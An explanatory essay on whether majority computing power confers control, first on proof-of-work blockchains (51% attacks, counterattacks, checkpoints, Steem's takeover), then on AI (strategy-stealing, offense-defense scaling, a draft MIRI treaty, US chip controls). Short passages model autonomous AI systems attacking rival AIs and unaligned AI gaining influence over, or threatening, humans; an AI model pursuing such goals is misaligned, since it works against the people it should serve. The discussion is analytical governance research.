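Moroz and colleagues report 18 double-spends from these data, on four of the 20 currencies: ten on Bitcoin Gold, six on Litecoin Cash, and one each on Vertcoin and Expanse. The tracker found none on Bitcoin or Ethereum. The 18 attacks moved about $240,000, of which $190,000 was on Bitcoin Gold. The one on Vertcoin moved $30 and the one on Expanse $10, which Moroz and colleagues take as a sign that attacking some currencies was very cheap. They also cite a press count of more than $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency stolen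 between 2014 and 2018, so reversing payments was a minor form of cryptocurrency theft.

The researchers chose currencies partly because they looked vulnerable, so the figure of four in 20 does not generalize to all proof-of-work currencies. The tracker also records when coins change destination, but not whether anyone lost anything as a result. After the attacks of January 2020, Bitcoin Gold's developers did not know whether the attacker had got anything out of an exchange, and thought at least one attempt had probably failed. The Vertcoin attacker's aim cannot be inferred from the $30. Lovejoy, who also maintained Vertcoin's software, noticed that attack in progress and intervened, according to the investment firm Castle Island Ventures.

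### Why small currencies that share hardware were the ones hit

A mining machine can work on any currency that uses its type of puzzle. Bitcoin Cash, an offshoot of Bitcoin, uses the same puzzle, but in February 2020 Bitcoin's miners computed about 20 times as many hashes per second. Miners can combine their hash rate in a pool, where they share the rewards and an operator decides what they work on. One of the larger Bitcoin pools had 16% of Bitcoin's hash rate. Moroz and colleagues calculate that if this pool had switched to Bitcoin Cash, it would have brought more than three times the hash rate of everyone already there. It would then have held more than three quarters of Bitcoin Cash's total hash rate.

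The safety of a small currency depends on all the suitable hardware in the world, including machines that have never worked on it. CryptoSlate's *Five most prolific 51% attacks in crypto* lists Feathercoin, Vertcoin, Bitcoin Gold, Ethereum Classic and Verge, and all five had little hash rate compared with what was available for their type of puzzle. *Ethereum Classic Double Spend Attack?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, notes that the blog had warned about small currencies with standard puzzles earlier on the day the Ethereum Classic news broke.

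An attacker could not do the same to Bitcoin, because there was no larger pool of suitable machines to draw on. In early 2020, the main marketplace offered hash rate for rent equal to about 0.5% of Bitcoin's total and 2% of Ethereum's. *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold* (Lovejoy, 2020) adds that Bitcoin's miners had paid for their equipment in advance and were reluctant to rent out much of it. This fits Budish's point that specialised machines tie their owners to the currency they mine.

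A pool can also hold a majority without using it to attack. The pool BTC.TOP held 50.2% of Bitcoin Cash's hash rate at one point in January 2019, which caused concern, but CryptoSlate does not list Bitcoin Cash among the currencies that suffered attacks.

### When victims fought back

If an attacker can rent a majority, so can the victim. An exchange that has lost a deposit can rent enough hash rate to extend the original chain until it overtakes the attacker's, which restores the deposit. The attacker may then rent more hash rate to retake the lead. Moroz and colleagues model this as a war of attrition, in which both sides keep paying to win the same coins.

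Their model has the attack hurt the currency, so that the coins in dispute lose value with every round. Let *v* be the value of the stolen payment, γ the share of that value lost per round, and *r* the damage to the victim's reputation if it gives up. The victim is sure to outlast the attacker if

*r* > γ*v*

Suppose the payment is worth $10,000 and the coins lose 10% of their original value each round. An exchange that would lose more than $1,000 in reputation then has reason to keep counterattacking after the attacker would stop. The threat of a counterattack deters an attacker who foresees this.

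Soon afterwards, between 8 and 11 February 2020, the tracker recorded eight reorganisations on Bitcoin Gold, involving about $120,000. They form three fights, one with four reorganisations and two with two each, and four of the eight appear to be counterattacks. Nobody knows who the participants were.

The fights support one half of the theory, since someone was apparently able and willing to retaliate, and the majority changed hands more than once within four days. But the model predicts that no attacks should occur, and these did. Perhaps attackers had not yet learned to expect resistance. The assumption about prices is also questionable, as Moroz and colleagues point out. Bitcoin Gold's price fell after the 2018 attack but rose after the one in January 2020, and Litecoin Cash's price hardly changed. If the coins keep their value, the attacker has less reason to stop.

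### Qubic's claim on Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its members' computers to outside tasks, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. The exchange Kraken suspended Monero deposits. Digital Money Box's *Kraken Halts Monero Deposits Amid 51% Attack on Blockchain* reports that Kraken confirmed one pool held more than half of the hash rate, but it also describes the majority as Qubic's own claim, which Monero's developers disputed.

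Lee and Kim tested the claim by estimating how many Monero blocks Qubic had mined. Monero's blocks do not show who mined them, so they combined records from their own computer on the network, records that Monero users had collected, and keys that Qubic published after each week. Anyone could use these keys to check which rewards had gone to Qubic. Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.38%) to Qubic. Its share exceeded 50% in a few single hours but did not reach 51% over any day or week.

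Even those few hours are weak evidence of a majority. Monero's miners find a block about every two minutes, or 30 an hour, and a pool with 40% of the hash rate would by chance find more than half of them in roughly one hour out of ten.

Qubic disrupted Monero without a lasting majority. While Qubic was active, competing versions of the ledger became more frequent and longer, and Qubic said it had replaced six blocks at once. The news site CryptoRank reported that a later reorganisation replaced 18 blocks, more than the 10 confirmations Monero users commonly wait for.

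Monero users resisted the campaign by watching Qubic's network traffic and trying to publish blocks that Qubic was holding back. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later withholding the information the observers needed, and its network became more centralised as it did so. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publishing changed any outcome, but they found that Qubic got 4.0% fewer blocks than it would have through honest mining. By mid-October, Monero's price was 1.0% lower than at the start of August, and Qubic's own coin had lost 43.2%. Qubic may still have valued the publicity.

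### Defences outside the contest of computing power

Few victims tried to outcompute the attacker. Most changed what they would accept from the ledger, or when.

The simplest response is to wait for more confirmations. After the attack on Ethereum Classic in January 2019, one exchange began to require 100 confirmations for deposits and 400 for withdrawals, according to *Ethereum Classic Under Attack*, a news report from that week. Another, Gate.io, covered its customers' loss of 40,000 coins. No wait is safe against an attacker who keeps a majority, but a longer one makes the attacker pay for hash rate for longer. How much that helps depends on the attacker's budget. The first reorganisation of August 2020 was nine times as deep as the 400 blocks that one exchange had required for withdrawals in 2019.

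A checkpoint goes further by telling the software to treat a certain block as final and reject any chain without it, however much work that chain contains. Bitcoin Gold's developers used one in July 2020. An attacker had spent nearly ten days secretly building a chain of more than 1,300 blocks, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack*. The developers noticed early and privately sent pools and exchanges an update with a checkpoint at the last honest block. When the attacker released the chain on 10 July, the pools' and exchanges' software rejected it. The attacker should have won under the rule that the chain with the most work prevails, but it got nothing because a few organisations had agreed beforehand to set that rule aside.

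A checkpoint requires users to trust whoever chooses it. Users who had not received Bitcoin Gold's update could have ended up on a different ledger from the exchanges. In October 2020, Ethereum Classic's developers chose a milder rule, which requires far more work from a long chain if it arrives late. *Mitigating 51% Attacks in Blockchain Systems Through Early Detection and Checkpoint-Based Defense* (Kebande, 2026) reports a simulation, run on invented data, in which checkpoints six blocks deep stopped 64% of attempted reorganisations.

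Exchanges can also stop trading a currency. Bittrex, which lost heavily in the 2018 attack on Bitcoin Gold, delisted the currency that September after its developers declined to cover part of the loss. OKEx, a victim of the August 2020 attack on Ethereum Classic, said it would consider delisting that currency too. Delisting hurts everyone who owns the currency rather than the attacker, so it pressures owners and developers to improve the currency's security.

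Finally, the law may deter attackers regardless of their hash rate. Most exchanges ask customers for their legal identity, especially for large sums, and Moroz and colleagues think the threat of a lawsuit probably explains why some very large payments have gone unattacked.

### When a majority undoes other people's transactions

Some majorities have rewritten the ledger to reverse a theft. In May 2019, after hackers stole $40 million in bitcoin from Binance, its chief executive considered asking the large mining pools to do the same by rewriting recent blocks, but he gave up the idea.

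Two Bitcoin Cash pools, BTC.TOP and BTC.com, went ahead that same month. Some owners had mistakenly sent coins to a type of address that works on Bitcoin but not on Bitcoin Cash, and after a change of rules any miner could claim them. When an unknown miner tried, the two pools replaced two blocks to stop it, apparently so that the coins could go back to their owners. The pools succeeded, as other users' software switched to the heavier chain as usual and no sizeable group refused it. Critics replied that pools could block payments by the same kind of agreement.

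The best-known reorganisations of 2026 were also repairs. In April an attacker exploited a bug in the part of Litecoin that hides payment details. According to the developers' account, quoted by the news site index.vn, miners running old software accepted the resulting invalid transactions and built on them for 13 blocks, until miners running corrected software coordinated and overtook them. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) reports that the episode lasted more than three hours. During that time, a trading service called NEAR Intents exchanged 11,000 litecoins for almost 7.8 bitcoins, and those litecoins disappeared when the invalid blocks were discarded.

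The developers insist that this did not roll back valid history. Computers running the corrected software would never have accepted the bad blocks, however many there were. The corrected miners' hash rate mattered because it gave everyone else a reason to leave the invalid chain.

In August 2026 the operators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by Crypto.com, discarded 11,000 blocks to undo a $74 million theft, erasing nearly two hours of transactions (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). A majority of the validators who approve Cronos's blocks agreed to the reversal. This is the most sweeping success among these cases, but it involved no contest of computing power because Cronos does not use proof of work.

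### When a majority wants to make the rules

In June 2014 the mining pool GHash.IO passed half of Bitcoin's hash rate. As far as anyone knows it did nothing with its majority, but miners and users were alarmed. Most of the machines in a pool belong to its members, who can point them elsewhere within minutes, so GHash.IO needed its members to stay to keep its majority. After members threatened to leave, it promised never to exceed 40% again.

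A more deliberate attempt came in 2017, when Bitcoin's limit on block size was restricting the number of payments it could process. In May, more than 50 companies signed an agreement in New York. They said they represented over 80% of the hash rate, along with many of the largest exchanges and wallet providers. The first step of their plan, SegWit2x, was SegWit, which changed how blocks store signatures but remained compatible with old software. The second step would double the block size limit, and every full node running existing software would reject the larger blocks.

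SegWit took effect in August, with support from many of the plan's opponents. The doubling of the limit never happened, although a majority of more than 80% had backed it on paper. The volunteers who maintained Bitcoin's main software opposed it, as did many people who ran full nodes, and traders on futures markets valued the proposed coin far below the existing one. Miners pay their bills by selling coins, so they had little reason to mine a coin that few people wanted. On 8 November, about a week before the planned date, the organisers called off the increase and admitted that they had not built enough consensus.

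Refusing to follow the majority does not always work for a minority. In 2026 some Bitcoin users tried to impose BIP-110, a proposed temporary limit on the non-payment data that people can store in transactions. They started their own chain, but it stalled (Faridi, 2026, *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*), and by August supporters were planning to revive it. No one had to attack the chain for it to stop, because proof of work makes it difficult for a small group to split off. Until the software next adjusts the puzzle's difficulty, the group has to solve puzzles meant for the whole network and may wait a very long time for each block.

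The clearest takeover involved votes instead of computing power. On Steem, a blockchain for social media, coin owners elect 20 main block producers, called witnesses, with votes in proportion to their holdings. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem's main website, and with it about a fifth of the coins. The previous owners had promised not to vote with those coins, but the witnesses feared that Sun would, so they changed the software to freeze the coins. In March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with their customers' coins, and Sun's side replaced all 20 witnesses.

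After protests, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes, and for a time neither side controlled enough seats to change the rules. Sun's opponents then left Steem and, on 20 March, launched Hive, a copy of the blockchain in which every user kept their balance except Sun's company and some of its supporters. Sun kept Steem, and in May its new witnesses changed the rules to seize about $5 million in coins from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to his opponents.

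Sun's majority therefore achieved more than any majority of hash rate in these cases. It let Steem's new witnesses seize other people's coins, which no miner can do. The seizure worked because the businesses and users who remained ran whatever software the witnesses adopted. But the witnesses could seize only what their opponents had left on Steem, and they had no control over Hive.

### How long such majorities lasted, and how far they reached

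None of the majorities used to attack other users lasted long. Qubic held more than half of the hash rate for hours at most. The deepest reorganisation of Ethereum Classic covered about two days of mining, and an attack on Bitcoin Gold lasted nearly ten days and failed. Long attacks are hard to sustain because rented hash rate costs money every hour, members can leave a pool, and the targets have time to change their software or stop trading.

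Majorities can last much longer when nobody uses them to attack. In February 2020, four pool operators together controlled more than half of Bitcoin's hash rate, and two controlled more than half of Ethereum's. Moroz and colleagues knew of no majority attack on either currency since 2015. These operators may never have tried to act together, so their restraint doesn't show that a majority always breaks up. Nobody has observed a large, unified and hostile majority that was willing to lose money for years.

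Attackers with a majority of hash rate reversed recent payments and took money from exchanges that had not waited long enough before treating those payments as final. They did not change a currency's rules or force anyone to keep using it. The pools that rewrote Bitcoin Cash's recent history and the validators that rewound Cronos did get users to accept the changes, but they were undoing thefts, and most users did not want to resist.

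A minority that leaves a proof-of-work chain is less well protected than the one that left Steem. Anyone can copy a ledger and continue it under their own rules, and Ethereum Classic, Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin Gold all began that way. But each started with a small share of its parent's hash rate, and those that kept the parent's puzzle could still be attacked with the machines that mined the parent. Bitcoin SV, which split from Bitcoin Cash in 2018, still used Bitcoin's puzzle when an attacker reorganised 14 of its blocks in August 2021. The news site Forkast compared that attack with earlier ones on Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Gold.

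## Does the blockchain result carry over to AI?

Whoever holds most of the computing power controls a proof-of-work blockchain because its participants have agreed to follow the chain with the most work. No such agreement binds people who train or run AI models. If a coalition with 90% of the world's compute finishes a new model, a developer with 1% can keep using its own, which works as well as it did before. The mathematical result therefore does not carry over to AI. More compute may still bring power over AI for other reasons, which depend on what the two sides are competing for.

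### The two contests side by side

| | Proof-of-work blockchain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the sides compete for | One shared ledger | Markets, military advantage, discoveries, and the ability to do particular things at all |
| What counts as winning | Having the chain with the most work | Sometimes beating a rival, sometimes reaching a fixed level of capability |
| Who must accept the result | Everyone who runs the standard software | Nobody |
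| What happens to the minority's work | Users discard its blocks and its miners lose the rewards | Its models keep working |
| What the majority sees | Every block that counts, because miners have to publish a block for it to count | Large data centres, but not necessarily what runs in them |

On a blockchain, the minority has to catch up with a majority that keeps adding blocks. A developer who wants a model that can do a particular task doesn't have to catch up with the coalition, because the task gets no harder even if the coalition's models go far beyond it.

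The coalition's progress may even help the minority. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that many people can use the same algorithm at once and that its spread is hard to control. A method discovered in a coalition laboratory can end up in an outsider's next model, whereas a miner gets no such help from the blocks it is trying to replace.

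Secrecy also works differently in AI. An attacker who builds a blockchain in secret, as one did on Bitcoin Gold in 2020, has to release it to gain anything, whereas a developer can use a model without announcing that it exists. Training a leading model is still hard to hide, which Sastry and colleagues count among the main advantages of governing AI through compute. But they warn that better algorithms and hardware may weaken such governance, and that some narrow models may be dangerous despite needing little compute.

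Chips that enforce agreed rules might give AI a partial substitute for the most-work rule, but only among actors who use those chips.

### Where relative capability decides

In some contests, the weaker side's work is worthless even though nobody has agreed to discard it. Suppose two trading firms use AI to spot mispriced shares. The firm with the faster model buys first and takes the profit, and the slower firm gets nothing, even if its model would have beaten everyone a year earlier. Success here depends on a system's relative capability (how it compares with rivals' systems) rather than its absolute capability (what it can do at all).

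Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the actor with the most compute tends to keep its relative advantage. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* spent on training compute:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ turns money into computation and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ turns computation into performance and improves as algorithms get better. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the largest, buys better performance.

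Suppose a capability takes 100 units of compute, the coalition has 90 units and an outsider has 10. If better algorithms halve the requirement to 50, only the coalition has the capability. After three more halvings the requirement is 6.25 units, and the outsider has it too. The coalition still has nine times as much compute as the outsider, which is what matters to a trading firm, but that lead doesn't stop the outsider from having a capability that may be dangerous.

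This calculation assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders may extend their advantage in practice, because they raise their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret. But developers may also publish a model's parameters or lose them to spies, which gives others a capability they could not have afforded to train. The advantage also shrinks when performance nears its limit, as it sometimes does. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model now brings almost no advantage at that task.

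Pilz and colleagues expect a small lead to bring large rewards in trading, law and entertainment, because one side gains only by outperforming the other. The same reasoning could apply to parts of a war or a race to make a discovery. But a trading firm that loses to a faster rival still has its model and may use it for something else. The leader would have to use its advantage to attack the rival to prevent that.

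The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model such an attack between AI systems that pursue their own goals. The leader tries to disable a follower permanently before the follower has prepared a defence. Let *A* be the time the leader needs for its attack, *L* the follower's lag and *D* the time the follower needs for its defence. The leader wins if

*A* < *L* + *D*

A follower that is 15 days behind and needs three days to prepare would be safe on day 18, so a six-day attack would succeed and a 30-day attack would fail. A compute majority might help by shortening the attack or lengthening the lag, but a leader that waits too long loses its chance. To end up alone, the leader also has to defeat every follower in time, while dividing its resources among the attacks. If it had a 92% chance against each of 20 followers, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating all of them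 would be only 19%.

### Copying the minority's strategy

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general reason why resources might decide the outcome. He considered a contest between humans and unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human goals. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of influence.

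In the compute version of the argument, a coalition has 90% of the world's compute and a rival has 10%. The coalition could divide itself into nine parts, each as large as the rival, and have every part copy the rival's strategy. If that strategy works equally well for all ten, the coalition ends up with about 90% of the influence, and its parts might do better still by working together. The argument does not depend on a rule that the larger side wins.

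The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof requires both players to have the same options, which may not be true in the AI case.

Christiano described many ways his assumption could fail. If humans cannot make advanced AI do what they want, they cannot copy a strategy that depends on doing so. Humans are also physically fragile, so an AI system could threaten their lives without being similarly vulnerable. Many people may care little about the long run, or may hand their resources to AI systems that later serve other ends, and influence then shifts to those who pursue influence.

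Fragility is the biggest problem for a compute majority. Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic. The coalition has the resources to copy the group's strategy many times over, but a second pandemic would not cancel the first. Strategy-stealing concerns how the two sides divide influence, and a group that only wants to destroy something does not need a large share of it afterwards.

### When one success is enough

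In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways individual efforts can combine to protect a community. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer security and illustrates it with a city under attack. If the city is protected by a single wall that everyone helps to build, its safety depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over the lowest part, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest one counts, safety depends on the best shot.

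Safety is a weakest-link problem when any one actor could cause the harm alone. Even if a coalition with 90% of the world's compute takes every precaution, an actor in the other 10% can still cause the harm. The attackers face a best-shot problem, because only one of their attempts has to succeed.

Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they gain participants, if effort is harder for some people than for others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds precautions too burdensome. When all participants are identical, their number doesn't affect reliability. The danger therefore comes from variety among the actors who have the capability, and the access effect increases that variety by giving the capability to people with smaller budgets and different aims.

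Some harms do depend on total effort. A propaganda campaign that needs millions of individual conversations takes a lot of inference, so an actor with few chips can run only a small one. A compute majority gives better protection against these harms.

Hirshleifer's example was an island where each inhabitant builds a section of the sea wall and the lowest section determines whether everyone floods. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a worried inhabitant could build a wall around their own land. On a square island with two owners, this takes three lengths of wall instead of two, but the neighbour's negligence no longer matters. A coalition could likewise secure its own computer networks without relying on outsiders to secure theirs, but it would find it much harder to isolate itself from a contagious disease.

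### The chance of at least one success

Let *n* be the number of actors who try to cause a certain harm, and let *s* be the probability that any one of them succeeds. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *s*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

With 20 actors who each have a 1% chance, this comes to 18%.

| Number of actors | Each succeeds with probability 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
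|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2.0% |

The formula does not include the coalition's share of compute, so the risk from 20 such actors is the same whether the coalition holds 60% or 99%, unless it uses its compute to change *n* or *s*.

These probabilities are invented, and real attempts may not be independent. If all 20 actors relied on the same model and the same plan, they might all succeed or all fail, and the chance of any success would be only 1%. But the actors may try again. If the 1% applies to each year and the years are independent, 20 actors have an 87% chance of at least one success within a decade.

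If the coalition develops a defence that stops nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, *s* falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk from 20 actors falls from 18% to 2%. If cheaper training then raises the number of actors to 200, the risk returns to 18%, so the defence has to keep improving as the capability spreads.

### Whether more compute buys a defence

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to protect everyone, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers with weaker models do. They add that even when models are near a performance ceiling, a leader with more compute can run more copies of a model.

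Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's. Each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, up to the total. The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found everything, this is

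*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

For a system with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Attacker's effort | Zero-days if the defender makes the same effort | Zero-days if the defender makes nine times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so even a ninefold advantage in resources hardly protects the defender. As both sides increase their effort, the attacker at first finds more zero-days. Later the defender begins to run out of flaws to find, and the attacker's opportunities disappear. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A compute majority has a real benefit here, because a defender with nine times the resources reaches the safe stage much sooner and suffers less on the way. But the defender's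 safety depends on finding almost all the flaws, and having more resources than the attacker does not guarantee that.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly introduce. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would clearly win in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. They also note that AI tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. But someone still has to install the repairs. A hospital that runs old software remains exposed no matter how much compute the coalition used to find its flaws.

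The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. An attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap in a thinly held border, but a large enough defending army leaves no gaps. The pattern emerges when four conditions hold:

- a fully defended point is safe;
- the defender can eventually cover every point;
- at lower levels of investment, some points remain exposed;
- the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some point.

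Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and 90% of interceptors hit, about one missile gets through when the attacker fires 10, and about ten get through when it fires 100, even though the defender has also fired ten times as many interceptors. Drone swarms might be easier to block, since defending drones can hover around a target and each can take on several attackers, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

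History offers limited guidance. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, citing a long record of death rates in conflict that shows no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* grants that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For instance, if attacks became easier, threatened countries might surrender sooner, and deaths could stay the same.

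An attacker may also decide that an attack is not worth the effort. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, each weighs the cost of effort against what it stands to gain or lose. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its stakes than the attacker's, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. This favours a coalition with cheap compute and a great deal to lose. If the attacker cares enough about success, the result reverses and the defender has to make its maximum effort indefinitely.

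The idea that more compute brings safety is hardest to defend in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. If it did, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the cure. They instead suggest defences such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These could lower *s* considerably, but they depend on laws and suppliers' cooperation, and a government could introduce them without holding much compute.

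Where no defence lowers *s* far enough, the coalition has to reduce *n*, and it needs enforcement power to deny the capability to actors who do not want to give it up.

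## By what means could a compute majority enforce a rule?

To keep a capability from people who want it, a coalition can refuse to sell them chips, stop renting them computers, reward them for complying, shut them out of its markets, inspect their data centres or use force. Holding most of the world's compute helps with only a few of these.

The most detailed plan for using them together is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for MIRI. MIRI is a research group that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

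### The rule to enforce

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Size of the training run | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

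The ceiling is lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. The treaty doesn't try to stop people from running models that anyone can already download.

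Outsiders can't easily count the calculations in someone else's data centre, so the treaty limits chips as well. Any connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The largest legal unmonitored cluster would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the lower threshold, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper one.

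### Watching the chips

Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters on their territory. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and Scher and colleagues think the same is probably true of sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect that clusters with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

At registered sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check that the operator described it truthfully. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a site restricted to slow cables could run models but not train them. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off.

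Enforcement depends on access to the chips and their owners. A government can order owners on its territory to report their chips, examine distributors' sales records and send in the police, whether it has 2% of the world's compute or 70%. Abroad, it has to rely on satellites, informants and other intelligence unless the local government admits inspectors. Scher and colleagues write that the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just their share of the total. A coalition that doubles its own stock raises its share without reducing the number of unmonitored chips held by outsiders.

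### Refusing chips and the machines that make them

Members of the treaty would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to everyone else. For chip-making equipment, even a sale between members would need the consent of the treaty's ruling council, because a chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can produce chips for much longer, including after its government has left the treaty.

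Refusal can work because the supply chain has bottlenecks besides ASML. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI processors, and three South Korean and American firms make most of the memory. MIRI argues that refusal would also gradually reduce the compute outsiders already have, because their chips would wear out or become obsolete.

The power to deny a buyer compute comes from controlling the supply of new chips. Together, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could cut off a buyer more effectively than a country with many full data centres but no factories.

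### Four years of American chip controls

The closest real test is the US effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from China. Its goal is to slow a rival rather than to prevent every large training run, but it shows how much compute a determined buyer can get when the main supplier refuses to sell.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the compute available to Chinese companies by source:

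| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of Chinese models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, though the first estimate is, by its author's account, probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The first three rows add up to 1.8 million, which fits the 10% share of world compute that Epoch AI derived for China from trade data. Remote use increases that total by more than half.

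Smugglers supplied only about a sixth of the total. Chinese companies bought as much legally, partly because Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within each new limit. They bought about 1.5 million H20s, one of these weaker chips, before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, of which indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling, based on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of all smuggling is discovered. The median for 2025 alone is 480,000, three times the figure for 2024. The paper attributes part of the increase to the tighter controls of 2025, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to use smugglers.

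The United States has also changed its policy on which chip exports to refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, used to presume that it would deny licenses to export certain chips to China. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China to half of what its maker ships to American customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that sales of Nvidia's H200 nevertheless stalled while both governments' rules remained unsettled, and that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026.

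Controls on components and machinery have worked better. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Much of Huawei's earlier output relied on processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and its stockpiles are running out. If it had to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The think tank IFP estimates that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China.

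Even so, 880,000 H100-equivalents is an enormous number under a treaty that covers clusters of more than 16. One per cent of them, 8,800, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half if the chips worked as efficiently as H100s. Huawei's chips would probably take longer because its software is less mature, but they would not take years.

DeepSeek trained V3 and its successor R1 while the controls were in force, and both exceeded the treaty's ceiling. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at only several months. That lead might well be smaller without the controls. They have left China with far less compute, but they haven't stopped a country with its resources from training large models.

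### Cutting off the cloud

Owning most of the world's data centres gives a coalition power because it can refuse to rent them out. Until November 2026 the United States made little use of this power. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The deal was legal and gave Tencent access to the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s.

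Alibaba and ByteDance already train their main models in Southeast Asia, even though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, given the delay in sending data.

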